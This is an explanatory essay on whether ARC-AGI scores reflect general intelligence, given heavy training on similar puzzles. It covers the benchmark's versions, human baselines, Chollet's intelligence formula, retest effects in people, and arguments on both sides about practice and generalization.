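# Does ARC-AGI Measure General Intelligence When Systems Can Train on Similar Puzzles and Try Many Times?

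## The puzzles, the scoring and the three versions

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and runs a yearly competition on it. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few small colored grids before and after some change. The test taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The series is meant to test whether a system can discover an unfamiliar rule rather than perform a skill it has practiced.

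AI systems mostly failed these puzzles for years but now solve most of them. In May 2025 the best models tested solved 3% of the hidden puzzles in the second version. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 solved 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the official score table. People disagree about what this shows, because developers can train a system on huge numbers of similar puzzles and let it work through many candidate answers before it submits one. The title of a 2025 article on the technology news site The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, expresses the skeptical view. The ARC Prize foundation is more positive. Its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called a near-perfect result on the third version "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declined to call the model AGI, which the foundation defines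 as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The disagreement matters in practice because people use ARC-AGI scores as evidence of how well AI reasons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in documents released with their models in 2025.

### One puzzle in words

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the second version, opens with a puzzle about holes. The input grid contains colored rectangles with holes and other shapes that also have holes. In the output grid, the other shapes have taken on particular colors, and no text explains why. An input grid and its solved output form a demonstration pair, and a puzzle typically has two to five pairs.

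A solver who looks at one pair can usually think of several rules that fit it, such as that the large shapes turn blue, or that the ones on the left do. Further pairs rule out the wrong guesses. In this puzzle the rectangles work as a key, and each shape takes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the blue rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes turns blue. The solver has to notice that the rectangles stand for something other than themselves, with a meaning that exists only in this puzzle, and that the number of holes matters while size and position do not. Chollet and his coauthors wrote that, as of 2025, symbols of this kind were a major challenge for the leading AI systems.

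The solver then gets a test input, a new grid with no output beside it, and must build the whole output grid, which can be as large as 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition, that solvers get two answers per test input. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a solver who grasps the rule but miscolors one cell out of 900 gets no credit for that answer.

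Blind guessing is hopeless because the answer must match exactly, and even a three-by-three output has a billion possible colorings. The second answer helps mainly when the demonstration pairs fit two plausible rules, since the solver can submit one grid for each. The two-answer limit applies only to submitted answers. A system may generate and discard thousands of candidates before it submits two, and the scoring doesn't count them.

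### Fluid intelligence and Core Knowledge

Psychologists call the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. They call accumulated knowledge and practiced skill, such as a chess player's memory for openings, crystallized intelligence. *ARC-AGI Series*, the ARC Prize foundation's account of its design principles, names fluid intelligence as the target. This follows from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which roughly equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring new skills. A test of that efficiency has to use problems that can't be solved with stored knowledge alone.

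Every test has to assume some knowledge, however, and ARC-AGI puzzles assume what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls Core Knowledge, the basic notions that all humans acquire very early, typically before the age of four. These include simple counting, symmetry, the difference between inside and outside, the idea that an object holds together and persists, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world. A puzzle in written English would favor whoever already knew English, human or machine, and the result would be a weaker measure of the ability to generalize. The puzzle about holes fits this restriction well, since a small child can count holes and match colors.

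The other safeguard is that every puzzle has its own rule. If fifty puzzles shared one rule, a system could learn it from the first few and use it to solve the rest. Chollet and his coauthors say the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any particular puzzle in advance. People write the puzzles by hand to keep them varied. For the second version, reviewers also compared candidate puzzles side by side and treated two as redundant if a single program would probably solve both.

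Giving each puzzle its own rule only partly prevents programs from reusing known methods, because the rules all draw on the same short list of basic notions. In the 2020 competition, the winning program searched through combinations of simple, hand-written grid operations for each puzzle and solved about 20% of the hidden set. Chollet and colleagues report that, in a later analysis of all the teams' entries, 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one team. Most teams used some variation on the same brute-force search. Nobody would credit those programs with much fluid intelligence, yet mechanically recombining known parts was enough to solve nearly half of the hidden puzzles. The problem is more serious with modern systems, which have far more practiced parts to recombine.

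### The versions and their test sets

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, had 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 hidden puzzles. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation added another 100 hidden puzzles for testing commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. The designers kept the format but aimed to remove puzzles that brute-force search could solve and to widen the range of difficulty. The grids are generally larger, with more objects, and the rules have more parts. In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the colored objects outside it and fits them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on where the last one landed. In a third, shapes stack up on the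 left or the right depending on a cue such as the color of their outline. The average puzzle took people 2.7 minutes in the designers' original tests. The later ARC-AGI-3 paper gives a figure of about five minutes. Both are several times the half-minute for the first version.

AI systems scored far lower after the change. The program that won the 2024 competition, built by a team called the ARChitects, scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A released version of OpenAI's o3, one of the early reasoning models (language models trained to write out long working before they answer), fell from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise. People also took longer on the new puzzles, so some of the fall reflects greater difficulty. But people still solved most of the puzzles they tried, while the AI systems solved almost none, despite their earlier success with the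 same format.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small turn-based games. The player receives no instructions or stated goal and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of moves a system needs with a human baseline.

A version number is not enough to identify a score, because each version comes in several sets:

- Anyone can look at the public set, so its puzzles can end up in training data. The foundation publishes part of it for exactly that use.
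- The foundation keeps the semi-private set off the internet but shows it to commercial models through their APIs, the connections by which outside users send a model their queries. The puzzles therefore pass through the servers of AI companies, and Chollet and colleagues concede some risk of leakage.
- The fully private set serves only for final competition scoring. Entrants hand over their programs, which run without internet access on fixed hardware.

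ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 fully private puzzles. The designers divided them so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the evaluation sets. Semi-private and fully private scores are therefore comparable, at least for people.

In the competition, the "public leaderboard" shows results on semi-private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which is therefore a score on hidden puzzles. The 75% that the startup Poetiq announced in December 2025, as reported by The Decoder, was on public puzzles. A model that runs only on its maker's servers cannot be tested on the fully private puzzles without exposing them, so the strongest commercial models have only semi-private scores. The fully private scores come from systems small enough to run on the competition's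 hardware.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The common claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI does not describe a typical person. For the first version, the claim comes from two people who took the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. Two testers are weak evidence for a claim about humans, and the designers list the lack of a reliable human baseline among the faults of ARC-AGI-1.

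The foundation did much better at testing ARC-AGI-2 on people. It brought 407 people into supervised sessions and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A candidate puzzle advanced only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within their first two tries. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final set, and at least two solved it.

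People score 100% because the designers removed the puzzles that people could not solve. The figure still shows that each remaining puzzle is within reach of some members of the public who had no special training. Without that assurance, a machine's failure might only mean that the puzzle was broken.

Individual performance was a good deal lower. Participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, and 75% of attempts succeeded when counted by puzzle. In both figures, an attempt was any look at a puzzle lasting more than five seconds, so people who glanced and moved on lower the averages. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample of the population. Their performance showed no clear relationship with their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. The result gives that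 view some support, though participants reported their own backgrounds.

A system that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 thus does better than the average participant but worse than the pooled human panel, so journalists can accurately describe its score as either "above human" or "below human". The panel is the stricter comparison, but it is slightly unfair to compare the combined successes of different people with those of a single system.

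### Two kinds of contamination

Some test sets are kept hidden because a system that has already seen the answers can repeat them without being able to solve the puzzles. Researchers call it test-data contamination when the test items, or near copies of them, are in the training data.

In task contamination, the training data contains many items of the same kind as the test items, but not the test items themselves. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give an example from school mathematics. A model trained on only three word problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by something like muscle memory. They consider test-data contamination more severe, but argue that both kinds can raise a score without any step-by-step reasoning. Their example is a thought experiment that shows how practice could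 replace reasoning, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

Keeping puzzles secret protects against test-data contamination but not against task contamination. Some exposure is deliberate, since the foundation publishes training puzzles to teach the format and the Core Knowledge behind it. The dispute is over the amount of exposure. Because a program can check solutions to these puzzles, a developer can repeatedly have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this can scale to millions of puzzles.

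The foundation believes that something of the sort has happened with the leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. In its working, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's color code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show that hidden puzzles had leaked, because the color code is public. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped. Calling it "contamination" also assumes that practice on other puzzles is a defect in the test, while a defender of the scores would call it learning.

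### Best scores by year

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until 2024. The best score was around 34% at the start of that year, even though developers had scaled up their language models more than ten-thousandfold since 2020. Then ARC Prize (2024) reported a rise from 33% to 55.5% in a single competition. The latest competition results came out on December 4, 2026, and Faisal (2026) summarized them for a technology news site in *ARC Prize 2026*.

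| Date | Version | Test set | Best score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Fully private | 20% | Competition winner | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Fully private | 55.5% | MindsAI, competition entry | Chollet and colleagues |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 88% | OpenAI o3 preview | Chollet and colleagues |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 3% | OpenAI o3 and o3-mini | Chollet and colleagues |
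| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fully private | 24.03% | NVARC, competition winner | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Chollet and colleagues |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Below 1% | Leading commercial models | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 98.5% | GPT-6.2, tied with others | ARC Prize |
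| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 100% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fully private | 91.25% | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | Faisal |

Scores fell from 88% to 3% between late 2024 and May 2025 because the test changed, not because the systems got worse. The systems also had very different budgets, with the o3 preview using an estimated $20,000 of computing per puzzle to score 88% and the 2025 competition winner using 20 cents per puzzle. The 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on software that lets the model carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. Faisal reports that with the foundation's standard software, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

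ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leaders, because ten entries in the official table, from June to November 2026, share the top score of 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly at the same point, and 2026 was its last year as a competition, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Four teams passed the foundation's 85% target for its main prize.

Chen's 91.25% deserves more attention than the slightly higher commercial scores because leaked test items are unlikely to explain it. The system ran offline, on puzzles that the foundation had never sent to a commercial model. Heavy practice on similar puzzles could still explain the score.

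## The argument that practice can buy a score without intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, already raised the worry about practice. It argues at length against judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Chollet sees skill as the output of intelligence, but a developer who can give a system unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can also "buy" any level of skill at a task without making the system able to cope with a different one.

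### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s many people thought chess required the full range of rational thought. The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities human players use, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed a champion machine would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, mainly by searching through possible moves. Deep Blue needed none of the general abilities on Newell's list, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it was much use beyond similar board games.

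We can usually infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned it using a general ability to learn that would have served for many other skills. We can't infer this about a machine that acquired its skill another way. If an engineer works out the solution to an IQ question and writes it down as a program, the program's correct answer is evidence of the engineer's intelligence rather than its own. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

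Training data is the other way to gain skill without intelligence. Chollet imagines a system that stores every situation it has met with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. The system generalizes a little, since it can tolerate small differences, but more data never improves this ability because its way of judging similarity is fixed. With unlimited examples, it could still master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough.

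His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems in general were much like the lookup table. He accepted that later ones might generalize more strongly, but thought that high skill after unlimited practice could never show that they did.

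### Counting what the developer knows

Researchers normally test generalization by giving a system examples that were not in its training data. Chollet objects that this ignores whatever the system's developer knew. In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Evans knew what the puzzles were like, worked out a general method for solving them, and coded it, so the program's score in effect measured Evans's ability to solve them.

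Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. ARC-AGI needs hidden puzzles because a developer who has seen a puzzle can solve it on the system's behalf.

Chollet also grades generalization by how far it reaches. Local generalization covers new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization covers a wide category of tasks, including ones the developer did not foresee. A household robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have broad generalization. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test this broad kind, and much of the later dispute is about whether heavy practice turns the benchmark into a test of local generalization.

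### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In words, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [task value × skill × expected value of (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

Most of the terms rest on a notion from algorithmic information theory, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and let H(s | t) be the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to work from. For any task, let Sol be the shortest program that performs well enough to count as solving it. The terms are then as follows:

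- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. Task value is a weight for how much we care about that task, and Chollet accepts that it is subjective.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training: (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) ÷ H(Sol).
- Experience is the relevant new information that training offers. At each step, it is the amount by which the new data shortens the program still needed to get from the current system to Sol. Chollet adds up these amounts and divides by H(Sol).
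- Generalization difficulty is H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) ÷ H(Sol), where TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. It is the share of the solution that would still be missing if someone had both TrainSol and the untrained system to work from.
- The expected value runs over the possible courses of training that lead the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower.

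Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. Suppose the training examples label the point −0.75 false and the point 0.15 true. About the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is true. The short rule labels it false, while a longer program that stores both training points and uses the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fits the training examples also passes the test, the generalization difficulty is zero and the test requires no adaptation.

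Suppose two systems both score 80% on a hidden set of puzzles, to use invented numbers. System A trained on 400 puzzles, and System B trained on five million puzzles that resemble the hidden ones. In this example, the whole test counts as one task, the practice puzzles count as the experience, and each system reaches its score every time.

| Invented quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
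| Practice puzzles | 400 | 5 million |
| Score | 80% | 80% |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Since the skill and the task value are the same, the formula rates System A as 50 times more intelligent. System B has a smaller numerator because its difficulty is low: a program that does well on five million similar puzzles needs little change to do well on the test. It also has a larger denominator because it has taken in far more information. Its experience can exceed 1 because it learns slowly, and the formula counts the same information repeatedly until the system learns it.

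The formula doesn't penalize a training set for its size alone. If System B had learned everything it needed from the first 400 puzzles, the remaining puzzles would have added nothing to its experience, though they would still have lowered the difficulty of the test. Measuring System B only after its training wouldn't help it. The practice would then count as priors, and the generalization difficulty would be close to zero because the "initial" system would already contain most of the solution.

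An ARC-AGI score measures only skill, so both systems score 80%. Chollet planned to control practice through the design of the test, and never proposed calculating the rest of the formula for each entrant. He wanted a benchmark that nobody could practice for in advance, and he advised against any task for which a developer could generate new data at will. He believed that if puzzles were written by hand, each with its own rule, it would be hard to generate similar ones artificially. If he was wrong, the score cannot distinguish System A from System B.

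### How practice can cover the space of puzzles

By 2026 the designers thought the belief was wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a training loop in which a model repeatedly invents puzzles, solves them and learns from the reasoning behind the correct answers, so nobody has to write similar puzzles by hand. Practicing the reasoning is more useful than practicing the answers, because a line of reasoning such as "the shapes differ in their number of holes, so check whether the colors follow the holes" applies to a whole family of puzzles rather than just one.

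To illustrate dense coverage with more invented numbers, suppose every puzzle combines two operations from a list of 200, such as counting holes or reflecting a shape. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so a million random practice puzzles would include each pair about 50 times. A hidden puzzle would still have a grid that the model had never seen, but the model would have practiced that pair of operations many times. With three operations per puzzle, there are about 1.3 million combinations, and a million practice puzzles would miss nearly half of them. Ten million would miss fewer than one in a thousand. Dense coverage is still possible with longer rules, but it takes more practice puzzles.

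Chollet deliberately left the set of possible ARC-AGI puzzles without a formal definition, so no developer can list every operation and train a model on each one. Even a well-practiced model has to recognize which familiar combination a puzzle uses from only a few demonstration pairs. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore claims that dense practice greatly reduces the need to adapt to a new puzzle, and may remove it.

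Hiding the test puzzles doesn't solve this problem. If the hidden puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, a model with enough practice has trained on puzzles similar to nearly all of them. It again resembles the lookup table, except that it stores ways of reasoning instead of answers. The hidden set still technically satisfies developer-aware generalization, since neither the system nor the developer has encountered those exact puzzles. But the generalization difficulty has dropped, and a hidden set doesn't measure that. The designers conclude that hidden puzzles must now differ in kind from the public ones.

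This argument shows how a model could get a high score with little adaptation, but not that any particular model did, or how much of a given score came from practice. Chollet and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, don't hold the extreme version of the argument. They describe reasoning models as genuine progress and credit them with some fluid intelligence, which is a retreat from the 2019 comparison with a lookup table. On their account, practice can raise scores this way because these models can handle puzzles that differ somewhat from their training data, and heavy practice makes that difference smaller.

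*ARC-AGI-3* also makes the broader claim that current models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and a program can check the answers. ARC-AGI's first two versions meet both conditions. The paper says human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way, but it offers no evidence for this claim about humans, and people do get better at reasoning tests when they practice.

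### What practice does for people

People tend to score higher when they retake a mental test, which psychologists call a retest effect. The best-known estimate comes from *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007), which combined 50 studies covering 134,436 people. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about four points on the usual IQ scale. The gains were larger when people were also coached, and when they took the identical test twice.

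People also stop improving fairly soon. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found no further gains after the third sitting. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) found much larger effects in a recent experiment. It tested 203 people three times, and overall performance rose by about ten IQ points at each new sitting, with the largest gains on memory tasks and the smallest on creativity tasks. The lower figure is still the safer guide to a typical test, because it is supported by two very large reviews and the higher one comes from a single, fairly small study.

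The finding most relevant to ARC-AGI is that practice also raises people's scores on new but similar tests. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025), a review of ways to produce test questions, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternative version. But when the alternative differs only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they do on the identical test. Keeping the questions secret therefore does little to prevent these gains if people have practiced on questions that work the same way. The designers of ARC-AGI make the same argument about models.

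Getting used to a test's format has a negligible effect on people's scores, according to the same review, while coaching adds 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations. If models were like people in this respect, using a few hundred of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles to learn the format would do little to inflate their scores, but sustained practice would inflate them.

People who practice a test may score higher without becoming more intelligent. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, a review of many studies, gives three possible causes of higher scores on a retest: the ability being tested may improve, obstacles unrelated to that ability, such as nerves, may shrink, or people may learn skills specific to the test.

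Most of the evidence suggests that practice improves test-specific skills rather than general ability. Psychologists use g for the general factor behind people's tendency to perform similarly well across different mental tests. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite research by te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, who found that retest gains are largest on the subtests that reflect g least. If practice raised general ability, one would expect the opposite. Sommer and Arendasy likewise conclude that gains from retesting and coaching do not carry over to broader abilities. They think people learn which solution strategies suit which kinds of question. They describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people switched to more efficient strategies after a tutorial.

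Learning from practice may itself take intelligence, which complicates this argument. Sommer and Arendasy report that people with higher general ability usually gain more from a retest. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta, 2025) looked for learning within a single sitting, using 765 military recruits' answers to 34 pattern puzzles that drew on five recurring rules. One rule became easier as the test went on. Another became easier for some recruits and harder for others, and differences of this kind correlated with separate measures of ability. None of the statistical models fitted the data well, so the result is tentative, but it fits Chollet's view that intelligence is the rate at which practice turns into skill. On that view, the amount of practice someone needed to reach a score could be a good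 measure of intelligence, even though the practiced score itself is a poor one.

Chollet guessed that practice on the public puzzles would not improve people's scores on the hidden ones, though he said that someone should test this. People reliably improve with practice on other reasoning tests, so a modest gain seems more likely.

The evidence from people supports the argument about models only up to a point. It shows that practice can raise a reasoning score without raising general ability, at least in people, and that keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. But it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a model, because people level off after about three sittings with gains of a few IQ points, while a model can work through millions of puzzles. A model's gains also may not stay as narrow as a person's, because the two may learn quite different things from the same practice.

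### Objections to the definition

The logician Yuri Gurevich raises the main technical objections to the formula in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). Nobody can compute the formula's terms, because no program can calculate H(s) for every s. No program can approximate H(s) to within a fixed distance for every s either, because subtracting that distance would give a computable lower bound on H(s) that grows without limit, which a known theorem rules out. No one can therefore work out the generalization difficulty of ARC-AGI for a real model, which is why the example above needed invented numbers.

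He also shows that the terms depend on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which mathematicians usually treat as harmless. But Chollet uses ratios of lengths. Suppose the generalization difficulty is 1 ÷ 100 in one language, and a second language adds a million to every length. The ratio becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from requiring nearly no generalization to requiring nearly the maximum. One could choose a language carefully and fix it in advance, as Gurevich accepts, but the result would still depend partly on that choice.

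These objections are right about the formula but do little to weaken the argument about practice. Gurevich himself thinks the mathematics serves mostly as motivation and that Chollet's approach doesn't depend on it. Neither the chess example nor the practical rule Chollet recommends requires measuring program length. The rule is to compare systems with similar prior knowledge and see which one reaches a fixed level of skill with less experience.

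Chollet says it would generally be impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, so systems have to start with roughly the same knowledge, which for ARC-AGI means Core Knowledge. He wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors "should not be benchmarked using such a test". A commercial language model has much more extensive priors than that before anyone shows it a puzzle. By the 2019 standard, the leading models' scores were therefore never fair measures of intelligence, whether or not the models had practiced on similar puzzles. The foundation tests and ranks these models anyway, which is defensible as a way to track progress but not as an application of the original definition.

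Other critics doubt that intelligence is efficient learning. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it, and notes that some people ask where creativity fits in. He put the definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon it is supposed to correspond to. Chollet had anticipated some of these objections. He wanted a definition that would be useful for building and testing AI, and did not claim that his was the one true definition or expect broad agreement on it. That aim is reasonable, but it weakens any claim that a well-practiced system lacks intelligence, because the claim strictly applies only to intelligence as Chollet defines it.

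Under some definitions of intelligence, it doesn't matter whether an ability came from practice. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A system that became competent everywhere through practice would count as highly intelligent by this standard. But a high ARC-AGI score wouldn't be evidence of general intelligence even then, because colored grids are a single environment. Someone who prefers this broader definition still has to show that the ability extends beyond the puzzles.

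The hardest problem for Chollet's definition is separating knowledge from the ability to learn. His formula counts knowledge about the world against a system, as a prior, but not good strategies for learning, which he considers part of intelligence. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is partly subjective, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills. A model that has trained on its own reasoning about millions of puzzles may have learned a huge number of rules, but it may also have become better at finding rules. In that case, practice has produced some of the intelligence that the test was meant to measure.

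## The argument that solving unseen puzzles after training is still generalization

Some researchers think that practice makes a system better at finding rules, and that its success on hidden puzzles is good evidence of this. Cole and Osman (2025), members of the MindsAI team, defend this view in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. Their team's entry scored 55.5% in the 2024 competition after heavy training on ARC-like puzzles. They argue that this training gave the system what it needed to learn new rules during the test, rather than simply giving it the solutions.

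### A new rule in every puzzle

In one puzzle that Cole and Osman discuss, the solver must put four yellow cells at the corners of each red cell and four orange cells at the sides of each blue cell, while leaving cyan and magenta cells unchanged. A model may have practiced surrounding cells with other colors thousands of times, but it still has to look at the demonstration pairs to learn that red cells get yellow corners in this puzzle.

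Cole and Osman contrast ARC-AGI with Mini-ImageNet, a test of how well models learn new categories from a few pictures. Every Mini-ImageNet task is image classification, so a model that is already good at recognizing objects can score well while learning little from the new pictures. ARC-AGI puzzles share less structure, and a fixed idea of what counts as an object can mislead a solver because the right way to divide the grid varies from puzzle to puzzle.

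A trained solver still has to infer something to solve an unseen puzzle. If it has already practiced the same combination of operations, though, it may only have to infer details such as the colors.

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested whether systems can combine familiar operations in new ways. The systems trained on 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid, turning everything green or shifting the cells one column to the right. The seven test tasks combined the same kinds of operation in ways that did not appear in training. One system searched for a program one instruction at a time, looking at the resulting grid after each step, and solved 80% of the test puzzles. A small language model, trained from scratch on the same 14 tasks and using test-time training, solved 10%.

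The 80% result shows that a system can combine practiced operations in ways it has never practiced, although Ouellette gave it a hand-built language of grid instructions. Practicing the individual operations doesn't guarantee this ability, as the 10% result shows.

Training data can also accidentally include a rule that was meant to be new. Ouellette's training tasks included shifting cells to the right but never to the left, and the language model solved none of the left-shift puzzles. Ouellette then added flipped and rotated copies of the training puzzles, a common technique in the competition, and the model solved 90% of the left-shift puzzles. Mirroring a right-shift puzzle produces a left-shift puzzle, so the model had now trained on the rule it was tested on. Someone who knew only the original list of 14 tasks could mistake this result for generalization.

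The benchmark's designers count some recombination as adaptation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a system needs a stock of reusable functions to adapt to novelty, and it must be able to combine them into a new program when it meets a new task. A solver that combines practiced operations for the first time during the test meets this description. The argument from new rules is therefore sound unless training also covered the combinations, which is the claim of the dense-coverage argument.

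### Models with and without extended reasoning

Broad training data was not enough for older language models to score well on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. These models had trained on a large part of the internet, where the public ARC-AGI puzzles had been available since 2019.

Reasoning models did much better. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives these semi-private scores from mid-2025:

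| Model | Extended reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | No | 0% | $0.002 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 4.4% | $0.008 |
| Grok 3 | No | 5.5% | $0.009 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Yes | 16.5% | $0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1, May version | Yes | 21.2% | $0.046 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 35.7% | $1.25 |
| o3, high effort | Yes | 60.8% | $0.50 |

The two Grok models make the most useful comparison because they come from the same company and cost about the same per puzzle. The smaller one, which reasons at length, scored three times as high.

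In its 2024 post on o3, ARC Prize described older models as storing millions of small programs and fetching whichever one matches the prompt. It suggested that o3 instead searches for a line of reasoning that works as a new program for the puzzle, though it admitted that this was speculation about a system whose workings OpenAI had not published. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first version of the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize (2025) conceded that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", which is telling because it also argues that practice has inflated their scores.

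The comparison is hard to interpret because reasoning models write out more working during the test than older models do and have also had extra training in how to reason. Skeptics worry about this kind of training, so they would predict the same gap. The o3 preview had also trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, and when ARC Prize announced its score, nobody had tested a version without that training.

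A better comparison would vary the amount of reasoning within one model, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. With the foundation's standard software, the model scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With software that carried its earlier reasoning forward, it scored 96.7% even at "none". Extra reasoning therefore helped a lot in the first setup but very little in the second. These results don't settle the question for static puzzles, because a game gives a model many turns to build on what it has learned.

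The gap between the two kinds of model rules out the simplest skeptical view, that any language model with enough general training data could get a high score by recall. But the gap could come from either a general gain in reasoning or heavy practice at reasoning about puzzles.

### What people bring to the puzzles

People have had a lot of practice too. By the age of four, a child has been awake for roughly 17,000 hours, and has spent much of that time looking at and handling objects that persist, collide and fit inside one another. Most adults have also done jigsaws, played games and taken school tests. We still say that someone who solves a puzzle about symmetry has reasoned, even though they had seen symmetrical things before, so it would be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard.

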